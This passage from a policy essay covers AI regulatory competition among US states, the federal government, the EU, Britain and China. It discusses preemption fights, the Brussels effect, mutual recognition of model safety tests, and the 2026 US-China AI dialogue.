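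The pressure to loosen requirements has come mainly from Washington. In February the White House wrote to a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back next session.

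Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with a lighter one, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that a presidential order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A state that weakens its law under this pressure isn't competing with other states, but the effect on the public is the same as if it were.

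Congress has been more reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

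The technology industry has a reasonable complaint about duplication. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many different subjects. Its president, Matt Schruers, warns that some services may withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. The CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

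The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties but kept those for general-purpose models. Britain relied for years on existing regulators and a "pro-innovation" approach. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but hadn't done so when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) reviewed its record in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Britain's AI Security Institute still can't compel a developer to hand over a model. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A country in this position that acts alone risks losing investment and may do little to change how developers behave.

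Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Yet CSIS found that US state laws and bills, the EU's rules and the companies' Seoul commitments had converged on four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. They still differ in which models and risks they cover, and the EU's rules cover more of both.

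So governments have converged, but on duties that cost developers little, as the calculation above would predict, since *s* is small when compliance is cheap. This is much weaker evidence about whether they would agree on expensive safeguards at higher levels. If competition is weakening AI rules, it is probably doing so mostly by deterring governments from passing strict laws, and laws that were never passed are hard to count.

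### Whether Europe's rules spread by themselves

When companies apply one large market's rules everywhere, other governments can benefit without passing a law. Scholars call this the *Brussels effect*, after the EU's influence on products worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will work well for AI, partly because Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld products in Europe instead of changing them for everyone.

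CSIS also doubts that it explains the convergence so far. The American compute threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also influenced the EU's negotiators. The same experts worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report that shaped SB 53. Ideas can spread this way to a country with a small market, but nothing forces its legislature to adopt them.

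Some safety requirements should still spread to other countries without their governments acting. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans alone, and a test for biological dangers gives the same result wherever the customers live. Once a company has paid for these to sell in Europe, everyone benefits. But a developer can make its filters stricter in Europe than elsewhere. The EU can therefore do more for the rest of the world by requiring good security and testing than by requiring models to refuse more requests.

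### What could stop the undercutting

Market-access rules are the most practical remedy for a large economy, since a government can adopt them without waiting for other countries. Demis Hassabis's proposed tests would eventually become such a rule, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how his standards body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The United States could ban companies from offering a model that hadn't passed, but people abroad could still use it, and Americans could still download it if the weights were public.

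Countries could also accept one another's tests. If ten governments each required their own $10 million test, a developer would pay $100 million, but with mutual recognition it would pay only $10 million. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* recommends this. It also recommends that developers be allowed to sell a model only if they keep auditable records of how it was trained and tested.

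Mutual recognition has two drawbacks. A developer could take its model to the most lenient tester, so the participating countries would have to agree on a minimum standard and check each other's work. They would also lose the benefit of a second test. If each test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, one test misses 20 per cent, but two independent tests would miss only 4 per cent. A sensible compromise would be to share results for the lower levels and require a second test at the highest.

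A common minimum standard among allies would limit undercutting more directly. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects any harmonisation to form around clubs of countries with similar interests, and to meet resistance even there. A club with most of the world's paying customers could require every developer selling to them to meet its minimum, so developers outside the club would gain little from lighter rules at home.

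Inside the United States, Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect, because it would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal minimum. No state could undercut the others by setting rules below that minimum, though developers would still face different rules above it. Alan Butler of EPIC suggests reducing those differences by making federal law match the strongest state protections.

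None of these clubs would include China, so the two largest AI powers would need their own arrangement. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

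Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump also said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced common safety standards for frontier models or a way to verify them.

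The dialogue therefore doesn't yet stop either country from lowering its standards, but it could make a later agreement easier. Incident reports would give both governments better evidence of how dangerous their models are, and if that evidence were alarming, both might raise their estimate of *h*. Shared testing methods would help each government judge the other's claims. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could start with a modest step, such as having both countries' experts run the same tests on a model that is already public.
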